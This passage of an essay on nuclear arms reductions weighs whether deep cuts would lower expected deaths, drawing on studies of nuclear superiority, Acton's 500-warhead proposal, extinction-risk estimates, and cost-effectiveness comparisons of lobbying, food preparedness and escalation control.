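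Schelling distinguished between deep cuts and abolition, though people sometimes use this essay to argue against deep cuts. He thought "drastic reductions" obviously made sense, and expected large cuts in the Russian and American arsenals to make relations calmer. The race he feared is dangerous because the first few weapons would give their owner so much power. Countries with a few hundred warheads that could survive an attack would have little to fear if a rival built a few more.

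Rebuilding could cause trouble even if arsenals stayed well above zero. Acton called it the least discussed problem of deep cuts and probably the hardest. A country falling behind in conventional weapons might build more nuclear ones, and its rivals might do the same. He thought the danger would depend on how much each country's military plans relied on nuclear weapons, on the balance of conventional forces, and on whether outsiders could see what was happening in weapons factories.

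### Whether allies would build their own weapons

The United States promises to defend about 30 other countries, if necessary with nuclear weapons. If a smaller American arsenal made that promise less believable, some of them might build their own nuclear weapons. Japan and South Korea are the usual examples. If both did, the number of nuclear-armed states would rise from 9 to 11 and the number of pairs that could fight a nuclear war from 36 to 55, though most of those pairs have no quarrel.

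Acton concluded that a large arsenal does little to make the American promise to defend allies more credible. The best argument that it helps is that the United States could use it to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces, suffer less damage itself and so be more willing to fight for others. But Acton doubted that an American attack could ever destroy all of a major enemy's weapons, and if even a few survived, a president would still be risking American cities.

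Reppy and Kelleher argue that American troops stationed in allied countries do more to make the promise to defend those countries credible, because an attacker would have to kill them too. But they accept that allies want more reassurance than deterrence strictly requires. They quote a Japanese official who compared the American guarantee to a talisman whose workings Japan doesn't understand. A cut could therefore alarm allies even if it made no military difference to them. Whether they would respond by building their own nuclear weapons probably depends more on their confidence in the American government than on whether it has 4,000 warheads or 500.

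### Accidents, theft and mistrust

The simplest reason to expect smaller arsenals to be safer is that governments would have fewer weapons to lose, mishandle or fire by mistake. If each warhead has the same small chance of an accident or theft each year, independently of the others, the yearly chance of at least one such event is roughly that chance multiplied by the number of warheads. Cutting an arsenal from 4,000 warheads to 500 would then lower the yearly chance by about seven-eighths.

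The risk per warhead may not stay the same as arsenals shrink, however. Reppy and Kelleher describe falling morale among the Americans who look after nuclear weapons, as the weapons came to seem less important after the Cold War. In 2007 a bomber carried nuclear cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana without its crew knowing, and the base took 36 hours to notice they were missing. In 2012 three protesters, one of them an 82-year-old nun, broke into a nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee and went undetected for two hours. Both lapses happened after the American arsenal had shrunk greatly. Still, the risk per warhead would have to rise eightfold to cancel the benefit of going from 4,000 warheads to 500.

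Retiring warheads doesn't prevent false alarms, which come from faulty radars, satellites or computers. A cut reduces the risk that a false alarm will lead to a launch if it removes the weapons that leaders would feel they had to launch before an attack destroyed them, above all missiles in silos with several warheads each. Scrapping warheads already in storage would make theft less likely but would do almost nothing to prevent a mistaken launch.

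Cuts can also reduce the fear that leads to a deliberate first strike, if they leave both sides with forces like those in the last two rows of the exchange. Another advantage of cuts made by treaty is that inspectors can check them. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (2026) argues that mutual limits made the turbulent relationship between the United States and Russia somewhat more stable and reduced the risk of nuclear conflict.

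It is hard to tell how much of that improvement came from the treaties. Most of the warhead cuts came in the 1990s, after the Cold War ended, so better relations probably caused many of them. Gallagher (2019), in *Rethinking the Unthinkable*, thinks that advocates of arms control have paid too much attention to the numbers and types of weapons and too little to political relations between the leading powers. If she is right, both sides of this debate may overestimate how much cuts change the probability of war. A treaty might do more good through the contact and information it brings than by limiting warheads.

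### Statistical studies of nuclear superiority

Political scientists have studied past crises for effects of arsenal size. In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, Kroenig (2013) examined 26 confrontations between pairs of nuclear-armed states from 1946 to 2001. He counted each confrontation twice, once from each side, and found that the state with more warheads was more likely to get its way. He explains this by arguing that the state with the larger arsenal expects to suffer less in a nuclear war, so it is willing to run a greater risk of one.

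*Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2013), published in the same journal issue, reached a different conclusion. It studied more than 200 military threats, made between 1918 and 2001, that demanded a change from another state, such as giving up territory. Threats by nuclear-armed states were no more likely to succeed than threats by other states. *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, the Arms Control Association's review of Sechser and Fuhrmann's later book, reports that only ten of the 210 threats were both made by nuclear-armed states and successful. Their explanation is that nuclear weapons are good for deterring attacks but poor for seizing things or for punishing an opponent without serious consequences for the state that uses them.

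In *Survivability not Superiority* (2013), Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev rechecked Kroenig's data. The two entries for each confrontation are not independent, because if one side wins the other does not. Kroenig had tried to allow for this, but a coding error sorted the entries into 17 groups instead of 26 and made the result look more certain than it was. When Higgins and colleagues corrected the error and adjusted for the small sample, the p-value (the chance of finding a relationship at least this strong if superiority made no difference) rose from 0.003 to 0.072, above the usual limit of 0.05.

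They also questioned some of the cases. France was in the data for the Berlin crisis of 1961, when it had no usable nuclear weapons, and nobody knows whether India or Pakistan had more warheads in 1999. In their analysis, a secure second-strike force was more consistently associated with winning than a larger arsenal was. That fits the exchange between the two invented forces, but Higgins and colleagues warned against drawing strong conclusions from so few crises.

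Scouras reports another analysis of Kroenig's data, in which the state with the smaller arsenal was significantly less likely to win, although both sides' chances were very uncertain. He recommends slow reductions that keep the United States level with its largest rival. *The disadvantage of nuclear superiority* finds that superiority was associated with victory only when the two arsenals were of similar size. A state with far fewer weapons usually gives way before a crisis begins, so those that do enter one have the most at stake. Downes and Glaser (2026) argue in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* that both sides of the debate have neglected this kind of selection. If states avoid the crises they expect to lose, the remaining crises can't reveal the full effect of superiority.

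The probability of war depends more on who starts crises than on who wins them. *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* (Suh 2023) found that nuclear-armed states were no less likely to start a crisis against an opponent with a larger arsenal, and the result held for several measures of the nuclear balance. This is the best statistical evidence that a government could cut its arsenal without inviting challenges, although a crisis would still have to escalate a great deal to become a nuclear war.

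All of these studies are also limited as evidence about cuts because they compare one state's arsenal with another's. If Russia and the United States both removed 90 percent of their warheads, the ratio between them would hardly change. The findings apply more directly to a cut by one country alone, or to the balance between a reduced American arsenal and China's. Since the data contain no nuclear wars, no statistical method can use them to estimate how arsenal size affects the chance of one.

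### Acton's plan for 500 warheads

*Deterrence During Disarmament* (Acton 2011) is the most detailed proposal for making deep cuts safely. Acton drew on interviews with influential people in Russia and the United States and on the history of smaller arsenals, including those of Britain, France and China. He concluded that the number of warheads has little effect on most of the dangers people associate with low numbers. If so, the fourth premise is roughly true for a well-designed cut, and expected deaths would fall about as much as deaths per war.

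In *Low Numbers*, Acton (2011) proposed that the United States and Russia keep 500 warheads each, a tenth of what they then had, and that no other country keep more than about half that number. The 500 would include short-range weapons and warheads in storage, which earlier treaties had left out. Inspectors would verify that the rest had been destroyed.

Several of Acton's conditions address the weaknesses in the exchange above. The two countries would phase out missiles with multiple warheads. They would limit some highly accurate conventional weapons, which might destroy nuclear forces without using up any warheads. They would also open their weapons factories to closer scrutiny, to discourage rebuilding. Acton hoped that talks with Russia would help build lasting support in the United States for keeping missile defences in proportion to the threats from Iran and North Korea.

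Other conditions were political. Before making cuts that affected its allies, the United States would review security threats with them. Russia saw nuclear weapons as making up for its weaker conventional forces, so negotiators might have to deal with nuclear and conventional weapons at once. The United States and China would need to accept rough equality in the western Pacific, because the loser of a conventional arms race there would probably rely more on nuclear weapons. China would also have to reveal more about its forces, which it resisted partly because it feared that openness would make them easier to destroy.

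Most of these conditions are further from being met in 2026 than they were in 2011. Golden Dome goes far beyond a defence against Iran and North Korea. New START has expired. China would have to give up about three-fifths of its warheads to get down to 250. If it kept them all, it would have more than either of the two countries Acton expected to lead. His finding that deep cuts need not undermine security applies to cuts that meet his conditions. It gives much less support to a government retiring most of its warheads while leaving the missiles, defences and rivalries as they are.

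## Counting deaths, collapse and extinction

The fifth premise of the threshold argument is that only the number of deaths matters. Some people reject it because a nuclear war might also destroy organized society or humanity's whole future. If they are right, a cut that saves only a small share of lives could still prevent most of the harm.

### Three measures of loss

A loss function, L(n), is the harm that a war with n delivered warheads would do. Replacing D(n) with L(n) in the formula for expected deaths gives the expected loss. If only deaths count, and all count equally, L(n) is the damage curve, D(n).

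If we care about organized society, meaning working governments, industry, power and transport, L(n) may level off early in the countries at war. By McNamara's figures, the first 100 warheads destroy half of Soviet industry, so two states with a few hundred warheads each could still ruin each other. A deep cut would do more for countries outside the war, whose societies might survive a smaller famine.

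If the loss includes everyone who would otherwise have been born, almost all of it comes from wars that cause human extinction or a collapse from which civilization never recovers. L(n) is then far larger for those few wars than for the rest.

In *Reasons and Persons*, a work of moral philosophy, Parfit (1984) compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater" than the difference between peace and the 99 percent war, though he expected most people to think the opposite. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilization is only a few thousand years old, so extinction could prevent nearly all of the history civilization might have. Parfit thought classical utilitarians would agree with him because of the lost happiness. He thought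 others would agree because of the lost progress in science, art and justice, since the greatest achievements probably lie in the future.

The year before, Sagan had estimated that extinction would prevent the births of about 500 trillion people. He assumed a constant population, lifetimes of about 100 years and another ten million years of human existence, a typical span for a successful species. He wrote that, by this standard, extinction is a million times worse than a war that kills hundreds of millions.

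In a world of 8 billion people, Parfit's first step, from peace to a war that kills 99 percent, adds 7.92 billion deaths, and his second, from that war to extinction, adds only 80 million. The first step is 99 times as bad as the second if only deaths count, but the second is about 63,000 times as bad as the first if Sagan's 500 trillion future people are counted too.

Most people seem to judge catastrophes by the number of deaths. The Psychologist describes a study in which researchers gave 1,251 members of the British public several versions of Parfit's comparison. In the version where a catastrophe killed either 80 percent of people or everyone, fewer than a quarter of respondents thought the step from 80 to 100 percent was greater than the step from zero to 80. A survey can't show which view is correct, but a government that counted only deaths would probably be closer to public opinion.

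### One cut, two results

In this invented example, a cut rules out the very largest wars and turns them into medium-sized ones.

| Size of war | Share of wars before the cut | Share after | Deaths (millions) | Chance of ending humanity's future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 70% | 70% | 10 | 0 |
| Medium | 28% | 30% | 2,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Very large | 2% | 0% | 6,000 | 1 in 50 |

The next table applies two loss functions to the same cut in arsenals. The first counts deaths, and the second adds to those deaths Sagan's 500 trillion future people, multiplied by the chance that a war prevents them from existing.

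| What counts | Average loss per war before | Average loss after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 687 million | 607 million | 12% |
| Deaths and future people | 215 billion | 16 billion | 93% |

If only deaths count, a 13 percent rise in the probability of war would cancel the benefit of the cut, but if future people count too, the probability would have to rise almost fourteenfold.

Even if the future is shorter than Sagan assumed, the cut prevents over half of the loss as long as there would be more than about 1.4 trillion future people. The result depends much more on how sharply the danger rises between medium and very large wars. If a medium war had a 1 in 100 chance of ending humanity's future instead of 1 in 10,000, the cut would prevent only about 6 percent of the loss, which is less than the share of deaths it would prevent. Concern for future generations is therefore a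 strong reason for cuts only if the danger is concentrated in wars that the cut would rule out.

### How likely extinction or lasting collapse would be

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance that nuclear war will destroy humanity's long-term potential at about 1 in 1,000 over the next century. The estimate covers both extinction and a collapse without recovery. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, he broke it down into a 5 percent chance of full-scale nuclear war and a 2 percent chance that such a war would destroy that potential.

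Ord had expected a higher number when he began his research. He settled on a lower one mainly because the scientists now working on nuclear winter don't predict extinction. He also thought that New Zealand and south-eastern Australia could keep an industrial society going, partly by fishing. Most of the remaining risk in his estimate came from effects nobody has thought of. Scientists didn't discover nuclear winter until 38 years after the first nuclear weapons, so they may have missed something else. He therefore based his 2 percent on a judgement about the limits of knowledge, not on a model of how people would die.

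Ord later explained that, for nuclear war and several other risks, he had assumed collapse to be about ten times as likely as direct extinction, with a 90 percent chance of recovery. His 2 percent estimate then implies that a full-scale war would have about a 1 percent chance of causing extinction and a 10 percent chance of causing a collapse, which would have a one in ten chance of being permanent. If the chance of recovery were only 10 percent, the total risk of extinction or permanent collapse would rise from 2 percent to about 10 percent. Ord knew of people whose estimates of the chance of recovery ranged from 10 to 99.9 percent. He was fairly hopeful because civilization has arisen independently more than five times, but his interviewer, Robert Wiblin, pointed out that the industrial revolution has happened only once.

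In 2020, Rodriguez examined whether the survivors of a collapse would die out within about a generation. She considered three catastrophes.

| Share of people killed | Survivors | Other damage | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | "Exceedingly unlikely" |
| 90% | 800 million | Ruined infrastructure, nuclear winter | "Very unlikely" |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | The same, perhaps with biological weapons | "Fairly unlikely" |

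The worst war in Xia and colleagues' study starves 5,341 million people but still leaves about a fifth of the population alive, twice the share in Rodriguez's middle case. She thought extinction would become more likely than survival only when somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 people remained. Leftover food and supplies would give survivors time to learn to farm and fish, and the cold would last a decade at most. Survivors would also live far apart, so a drought or epidemic that killed one group would probably spare others.

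She illustrated the last point with 800 separate groups, each with a 99 percent chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that all die out is 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. But a nuclear winter would strike every group at once, and the chance of extinction would rise to 99 percent if their fates were perfectly linked. Rodriguez acknowledged that links between groups would raise the risk, and called her work a first step. She spent only an hour or two on some parts, including whether survivors would wipe each other out. She also left aside whether survivors would ever rebuild an industrial society, which matters as much as survival in Ord's estimate.

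Luke Oman, a climate scientist who worked with Robock on a 2007 study of nuclear winter, put the chance of extinction after a war producing 150 Tg of soot at 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. That is at least 100 times lower than the 1 percent implied by Ord's assumptions. Oman relied on a comparison with the volcanic eruption at Toba about 70,000 years ago, which humans survived with far less technology. He admitted that Toba may have cooled the climate less than he had assumed, in which case surviving it is weaker evidence that people would survive a nuclear winter.

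Vasco Grilo's 2024 estimate is lower still, at about 6 in a trillion per year. It combines the record of deaths in past wars with a three-step calculation: a 1.3 percent yearly chance of a nuclear attack, a 4.2 percent chance that the resulting war would leave the world short of food, and a one in a million chance that the shortage would cause extinction. Grilo based the last number on the typical lifespan of a mammal species, about a million years. But that lifespan reflects the risk of extinction in an ordinary year, so it is a poor guide to the risk during what would be the worst famine in history.

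Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest, were much closer to Ord. They counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people survived.

| Source of estimate | Chance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Median nuclear specialist in the tournament | 0.55% by 2100 | Extinction |
| Ord | 0.1% in a century | Extinction or permanent collapse |
| Median superforecaster in the tournament | 0.074% by 2100 | Extinction |
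| Grilo | 0.00000006% in a century | Extinction |

The highest and lowest figures differ by a factor of about nine million. Forecasters cannot check such numbers against past cases of human extinction, so the agreement between Ord and the superforecasters is weak evidence that they are right.

### Whether New Zealand would be enough

Much of the case for recovery depends on a few islands far from any likely target. Research by Nick Wilson and Matt Boyd, announced by the University of Otago, found that Australia, Iceland, New Zealand, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu could probably still feed themselves in an extreme nuclear winter. In their summary, they warn that losing trade and supplies could still have disastrous knock-on effects. Replacing imported machinery and fuel is harder for an island than growing enough food. According to a Toda Peace Institute policy brief, nuclear war would not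 end civilization everywhere, but New Zealand's recovery is uncertain.

*Why I'm less optimistic than Toby Ord about New Zealand* also warns of attacks by desperate governments, political upheaval, and perhaps more than a billion people trying to enter the country. It considers economic and technological recovery more likely than not, but the recovery of morals and institutions less certain. Nobody knows whether democracy or the abolition of slavery would happen again. A rebuilt civilization could be rich and populous but still much worse than the present one, and neither a death count nor an extinction estimate would include that loss.

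### Objections to counting future generations

A person-affecting view holds that an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody who exists or will exist. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, uses the example of a third child whom a parent could have had but never did. On this view, that child has lost nothing, and neither would the 500 trillion people who would never be born if humanity went extinct. The last step in Parfit's comparison would then add 80 million deaths and little else, and the fifth premise would be roughly right.

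This view has an awkward consequence, which Parfit called the non-identity problem. Major policies change who meets whom and when people have children, so after a few generations they change who exists. A policy that causes a disaster centuries from now may therefore be worse for nobody, because its victims would not otherwise have been born. Most people still think choosing such a policy would be wrong. Parfit agreed, but admitted he hadn't found a principle to explain why.

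Another way to give future people less weight is to discount harms by a fixed percentage for every year until they occur, as many economists do. Sagan's 500 trillion people amount to 50 million births a year for ten million years. Discounted at 5 percent a year, they count as much as about 1 billion people today, and the cut in the invented example again prevents only 12 percent of the loss. Parfit objected that a distant death is no less bad than an early one. He thought people should discount predictions for being less likely to come true, but not for time itself.

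Even someone who gives future people full weight may distrust a conclusion that rests on multiplying a huge number by a tiny one. Ord's estimate of about 1 in 100,000 a year, multiplied by 500 trillion people, gives an expected loss of 5 billion lives a year, far more than any estimate of expected deaths among the living. Grilo's estimate gives about 3,000 lives a year, less than 1 percent of the half a million annual famine deaths Grilo expects. Whether future generations dominate the calculation or barely affect it therefore depends on a probability that nobody can measure. Sagan advised people to consider the worst outcome "especially when its probability is not extremely small". Ord's 2 percent chance after a full-scale war meets that condition, but Grilo's one in a million does not.

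Present arsenals may also be too small to cause extinction, in which case cutting them would do nothing to prevent it. *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction* argues only that extinction from today's weapons is improbable, and it discusses the risk only from present arsenals. The world once had more than 70,000 warheads and could build as many again. Ord imagined an arms race in which a country expected to lose 99 percent of its weapons in a first strike and so built a hundred times as many. If only arsenals far larger than today's could end humanity's future, a lasting limit on their growth would protect future generations more than a cut from 4,000 warheads to 500.

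A nuclear war could also damage the long-term future without coming close to killing everyone. A commenter on *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated* agrees that the direct risk of extinction is low, and thinks concern for future generations favours work on artificial intelligence and, to a lesser extent, biological threats. But they warn that a war that wrecked the nuclear powers could disrupt international cooperation, undo the gains of liberal democracy, or release biological weapons while weakening defences against them. A few hundred warheads could wreck those countries, so deep cuts would offer little protection against this danger unless they also made war less likely.

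## Whether reductions are worth pursuing

Deep cuts could lower expected deaths and still be a poor use of effort if governments are unlikely to agree to them or if the same effort would save more lives elsewhere. Comparisons of the options suggest that the chance of agreement matters far more than exactly how damage increases with the number of weapons.

### What lobbying for cuts might achieve

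Tan (2023), in *Shallow Report on Nuclear War (Arsenal Limitation)*, estimated how much good donors could do by lobbying the United States, Russia and China to keep no more than about 350 warheads each, roughly the size of China's arsenal at the time. Tan works for the Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research (CEARCH), which looks for promising causes for donors. Tan concluded that each dollar spent on this lobbying would do around 5,000 times as much good as a dollar given to a top charity recommended by GiveWell, an American charity evaluator.

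| Step | Tan's figure |
|---|---|
| Deaths in an average nuclear war | 3.22 billion |
| Chance of nuclear war each year | 0.6% |
| How long the benefit of a solution lasts | Equivalent of 52 years |
| Healthy life lost with each death | 29.3 years |
| Chance that the lobbying succeeds | 1.5% |
| Share of the harm that the limit prevents | 48% |
| Cost of the lobbying | $17.6 million |

The first four figures multiply to about 30 billion years of healthy life. Adding injuries and lost income brings Tan's total to 38.8 billion.

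Tan starts from a high estimate of expected deaths. A 0.6 percent annual chance of losing 3.22 billion people means about 19 million expected deaths a year, nearly 40 times as many as Grilo expected from famine. The 52 years may also be optimistic, since New START lasted only 15. If a new limit lasted 15 years and arsenals then returned to their old size, the benefit would be less than a third of what Tan estimated.

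Tan subtracted the deaths from conventional wars that nuclear weapons now prevent, but these came to less than 0.001 percent of the benefit. That figure assumes that such a war kills 311,000 people, the average for the past century, although a war between great powers could kill far more. Even at 70 million deaths per war, the amount subtracted would be well below 1 percent of the benefit, provided Tan is right that nuclear weapons lower the yearly chance of conventional war by only 0.03 percentage points.

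Tan's final multiplication seems to leave out the 48 percent reduction in harm. A 1.5 percent chance of preventing 48 percent of the harm is worth about 280 million years of healthy life, or 1.6 million for each $100,000 spent. The published result is 3.3 million, which is what the other figures give on their own. Correcting this lowers the estimated cost-effectiveness from 5,000 times that of GiveWell's charities to about 2,400 times.

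A much bigger uncertainty is the 1.5 percent chance of success, which Tan reached by averaging two very different figures. The first, 17 percent, was based on how quickly governments had agreed to past treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The second, about 1 in 48 million, came from multiplying Tan's own estimates of the chance that lobbyists would persuade the United States (0.7 percent), China (0.3 percent) and Russia (0.1 percent). Tan gave the second figure about ten times as much weight, but it is so small that it adds almost nothing to an ordinary average, so the result is about an eleventh of 17 percent.

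In the comments on Tan's report, David Denkenberger argued that a geometric mean suits figures this far apart. Grilo used one with the same weights and found that lobbying would be only about 3 percent as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities. Changing the type of average lowers the estimate by a factor of about 170,000. Denkenberger also thought the low figure might be too pessimistic, because the three governments' decisions are linked and a cut by even one country would reduce the damage.

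Tan had little confidence in the estimate, which was based on a week of desk research and no expert consultation. Tan expected it to fall with further work and suspected that the estimated chance of success was still up to ten times too high. In 2025, Tan said that CEARCH had set the idea aside about two years earlier because it doubted that lobbying would work and because small changes in method moved the estimate so much.

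### The same estimate with a flatter curve

Tan first compared a limit on arsenals with other ways of preventing famine. Tan assumed that a war between Russia and the United States would involve about 1,200 warheads on each side, and that smoke rises in proportion to the number of explosions. A limit of 350 warheads would then reduce the smoke by 71 percent. Persuading governments to aim at nuclear forces instead of cities would reduce it by 56 percent, from 19.9 Tg of soot to 8.8 Tg. Tan chose the limit for the full estimate because it would reduce smoke more.

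The first premise of the threshold argument contradicts the assumption that smoke is proportional to explosions. Suppose, for illustration, that famine deaths rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of warheads between the wars in Xia and colleagues' table. Cutting the two sides' combined warheads from 2,400 to 700 would then lower deaths from about 4.55 billion to 2.95 billion, or by 35 percent. If only one side's warheads are counted, a cut from 1,200 to 350 would lower deaths by 37 percent. The real reduction could be larger, because the wars in that table also differ in which countries are attacked.

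This would have changed Tan's choice. Changing the targets would still prevent about 56 percent of famine deaths on Xia and colleagues' figures, so it now looks better than a limit, although nobody has found a way to verify a promise to change them. The headline estimate would also fall by about half, because the 48 percent figure assumes proportional harm too. But another step could change the estimate by a factor of 170,000, so halving it matters little, and a 35 percent reduction would still spare 1.6 billion people if the war happened.

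### Other ways to reduce the danger

Michael Aird and Will Aldred rated a range of goals in *Intermediate goals for reducing risks from nuclear weapons* (2023), published by Rethink Priorities, a research organization.

| Goal | Reduction in nuclear risk | Difficulty of making progress |
|---|---|---|
| Complete disarmament | Major | Almost impossible to achieve fully unless the world changes radically |
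| Partial disarmament | Moderate | Hard |
| Preventing or limiting build-ups | Perhaps moderate or major | Perhaps moderately hard |
| Reducing nuclear accidents | Major | Moderately hard |
| Hotlines between all nuclear powers | Moderate | Moderately hard |

Aird and Aldred thought preventing build-ups might be more promising than cuts, partly because fewer people work on it. Most of these ratings are Aldred's tentative personal views, and they wrote most of the review before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. They also planned separate parts on making wars less harmful and helping people survive them, but never finished those parts. The rating for partial disarmament may therefore reflect only its effect on the chance of war, not the lives a smaller war would spare. They tentatively considered lowering the chance of war the least promising of their broad categories for additional effort.

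In their 2024 survey, Williams and colleagues asked experts how much various policies would reduce the chance that nuclear weapons kill at least 10 million people by 2045. The table gives the median answers.

| Policy | Experts who answered | Reduction in risk | Chance of adoption | Chance with extra funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure crisis communications network | About 100 | 25% | 15% | 25% |
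| Failsafe reviews | About 100 | 20% | 15% | 30% |
| Treaty banning new bomb material | About 100 | 9% | 5% | 6.5% |
| Russian-American treaty like New START | 25 | 20% | 20% | 25% |
| Regular high-level US-China dialogue | 10 | 25% | 45% | 55% |

The network would let the leaders of all nuclear-armed states speak to one another directly, even after an attack on ordinary communications. In a failsafe review, each government would examine its own systems for ways that an accident, false alarm or mistake could cause a launch. Superforecasters expected smaller reductions from both, 15 percent from the network and 10 percent from failsafe reviews. Some participants doubted that governments would use the network in a crisis, since some governments have ignored existing hotlines. Others thought accidents contribute little to the danger.

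Multiplying the reduction in risk by the added chance of adoption gives a rough idea of what funding might achieve: 3 percent for the reviews, 2.5 percent for the network, 1 percent for the treaty like New START and about 0.1 percent for the ban on bomb material. These are products of medians, and very few experts answered the last two questions in the table. The ban is the closest of these policies to a general limit on build-ups, and its low score suggests that Aird and Aldred may have underestimated the difficulty.

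None of the six general policies in the survey would cut arsenals, and the survey would be a poor test of cuts even if one did. A treaty that reduced the deaths in a war from 5 billion to 500 million would not change the survey's measure, the chance of at least 10 million deaths. Williams and colleagues warned against using their results to estimate cost-effectiveness, because much of a policy's value probably comes from its effect on the rare wars with the most victims.

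### Stopping a war and feeding the survivors

Founders Pledge's *Philanthropy to the right of boom* argues for spending more on limiting the damage after the first nuclear explosion, the "boom" on an imagined timeline. This would include research on keeping a small war from growing, ways for enemies to negotiate a ceasefire, civil defence and emergency food. The essay argues that most of the harm would come from the largest wars and that nobody knows which efforts to prevent war succeed, so donors should also prepare for prevention to fail.

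Donors have mostly avoided this work. A search of a grants database found that it received at most a thirtieth of philanthropic funding on nuclear issues, and James Acton told Founders Pledge that even this seemed too high. About three-quarters of the money in the grants the essay lists went to research on nuclear winter and emergency food, so research on stopping a war received even less. Acton suggested that people on the left avoid the subject because they fear that admitting a nuclear war could be controlled would help justify new low-yield weapons, while people on the right fear looking like Dr. Strangelove, the mad strategist in Stanley Kubrick's film.

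Stopping nuclear wars early could save as many lives as a deep cut in arsenals. In the earlier example of small, medium and large wars, limiting every war to 500 warheads lowered average famine deaths by about a third. Stopping 53 percent of the largest wars after ten warheads would save as many lives. Nobody knows whether governments could do that. Participants in the Carnegie Endowment's workshops disagreed deeply about how escalation works, including whether anyone could control it after the first nuclear use.

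One objection is that preparing to limit a nuclear war could make leaders less afraid to start one. The essay replies that accidents and unintended escalation can happen anyway, and that civil defence might deter an attacker by making the effects of an attack harder to predict. It accepts the concern as valid and suggests that research on escalation could help settle it. The same objection applies to arms cuts, since both policies aim to make a war less deadly.

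A government can start preparing to feed people after a war without its enemies' agreement, and the preparations would also help after a large volcanic eruption. In a comment on the CEARCH report, Denkenberger cited an estimate that spending a few hundred million dollars on research and planning would save lives for $0.20 to $400 each, which would make it 10 to 10,000 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's charities. Denkenberger co-founded ALLFED, which does this kind of work. The estimate also depends on food production and distribution working after a catastrophe that nobody has experienced.

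By 2025, CEARCH also considered food policy more promising than arsenal limits. Tan favored measures such as keeping trade open, moving crops and redistributing food over developing new technologies. This fits Xia and colleagues' finding that sharing food and ending waste could in principle prevent famine even with 47 Tg of soot. CEARCH had recommended several projects to donors, but no donor had yet shown concrete interest.

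If the sceptics are right and little soot would reach the stratosphere, preparing for a nuclear winter would save far fewer lives. Keeping trade open would still help countries that depend on imported food, and stopping a war early would save lives whether or not the sceptics are right.

### Whether the argument makes build-ups harmless

If removing 3,000 warheads from a large arsenal would spare few people, adding 3,000 should lead to few extra deaths. Anyone who uses the threshold argument against cuts therefore seems committed to saying that a build-up does little harm.

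This is partly right for the largest arsenals. On McNamara's figures, going from 800 delivered warheads to 1,600 raises deaths by only a quarter, so a build-up that lowered the chance of war by a fifth would leave expected deaths about the same. Supporters of larger forces believe that more weapons would deter war, so the threshold argument helps their case.

Congress's Strategic Posture Commission made the best-known recent case for a larger American force in 2023, because it worried that the United States might have to deter Russia and China at the same time. Founders Pledge's *Is this a new nuclear arms race?* quotes the commission's forecast that China would have more than 700 warheads by 2027, more than 1,000 by 2030 and, if growth continued at the same pace, at least 1,500 deployed by 2035. According to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists, the commission wanted the United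 States to prepare to deploy more warheads. It also called for more bombers and submarines, and for several warheads on each land-based missile.

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States did not need to outnumber its competitors combined to deter them. The disagreement is largely about targets. If American planners want to be able to destroy China's missiles before launch, they have reason to want 200 more warheads for every 100 new Chinese silos. If they only need to be able to retaliate, new silos matter much less, as long as enough American weapons would survive an attack.

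Each premise of the threshold argument gives some reason to worry about build-ups. The first premise is that deaths level off as arsenals grow, which means that added warheads do the most harm when an arsenal is small, and China's is still fairly small. On the invented curve introduced earlier, 800 more warheads would kill 214 million more people if a state began with 200, but only about 100,000 more if it began with 4,000. The argument therefore implies that China's growth is more harmful per warhead than an equal American or Russian increase.

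The second premise concerns how many warheads a war would use. Governments would now have to load weapons from storage before they could fight the largest war in Xia and colleagues' study. If they deployed thousands more, they could fight a war of that size without this step, and leaders would have less time to change their minds.

The best defence of build-ups concerns the third premise, about targets, because a state with more warheads can aim at missile silos instead of cities. This lowers the death toll only if the state would then spare cities. The extra warheads could also lead an enemy to build more, so the total number aimed at cities might still rise.

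The probability of war, the fourth premise, depends more on the kind of weapons than on their number. The commission's proposal to put several warheads on each land-based missile would give an enemy more reason to strike first, as in the earlier first-strike exchange, but its proposal for more submarines would not.

The fifth premise matters to people who worry about extinction, because if today's arsenals are too small to end humanity's future, only a build-up could create that danger.

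A build-up is therefore close to harmless only if the state building up could already deliver thousands of warheads and its rivals don't respond. Founders Pledge warns that the cuts made since the Cold War are easy to reverse. Preventing a new arms race could save more lives than a deep cut, even though it wouldn't shrink arsenals.

### Other reasons for cuts

Some reasons for cuts have little to do with the number of deaths. The simplest is saving money, which Brodie and Schelling both accepted as a reason. Tan assumed that reductions would pay for themselves, because a government would no longer have to maintain and modernize the weapons it dismantled. But missiles and submarines are expensive to build and operate, so scrapping them saves more money than removing some of their warheads. The cut that saves more can also be more dangerous, because scrapping missiles left far fewer warheads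 to retaliate with in the first-strike exchange described earlier.

A second reason for cuts is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries have promised never to acquire nuclear weapons. In Article VI, all members promised to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament. Cuts by the five nuclear-armed members (the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom) would show that they take that promise seriously, which could make it easier to persuade other countries to keep theirs. The effect is probably modest, because governments that want nuclear weapons are usually more concerned with enemies in their own region. India, Pakistan and North Korea all tested nuclear weapons while the American and Russian arsenals were shrinking.

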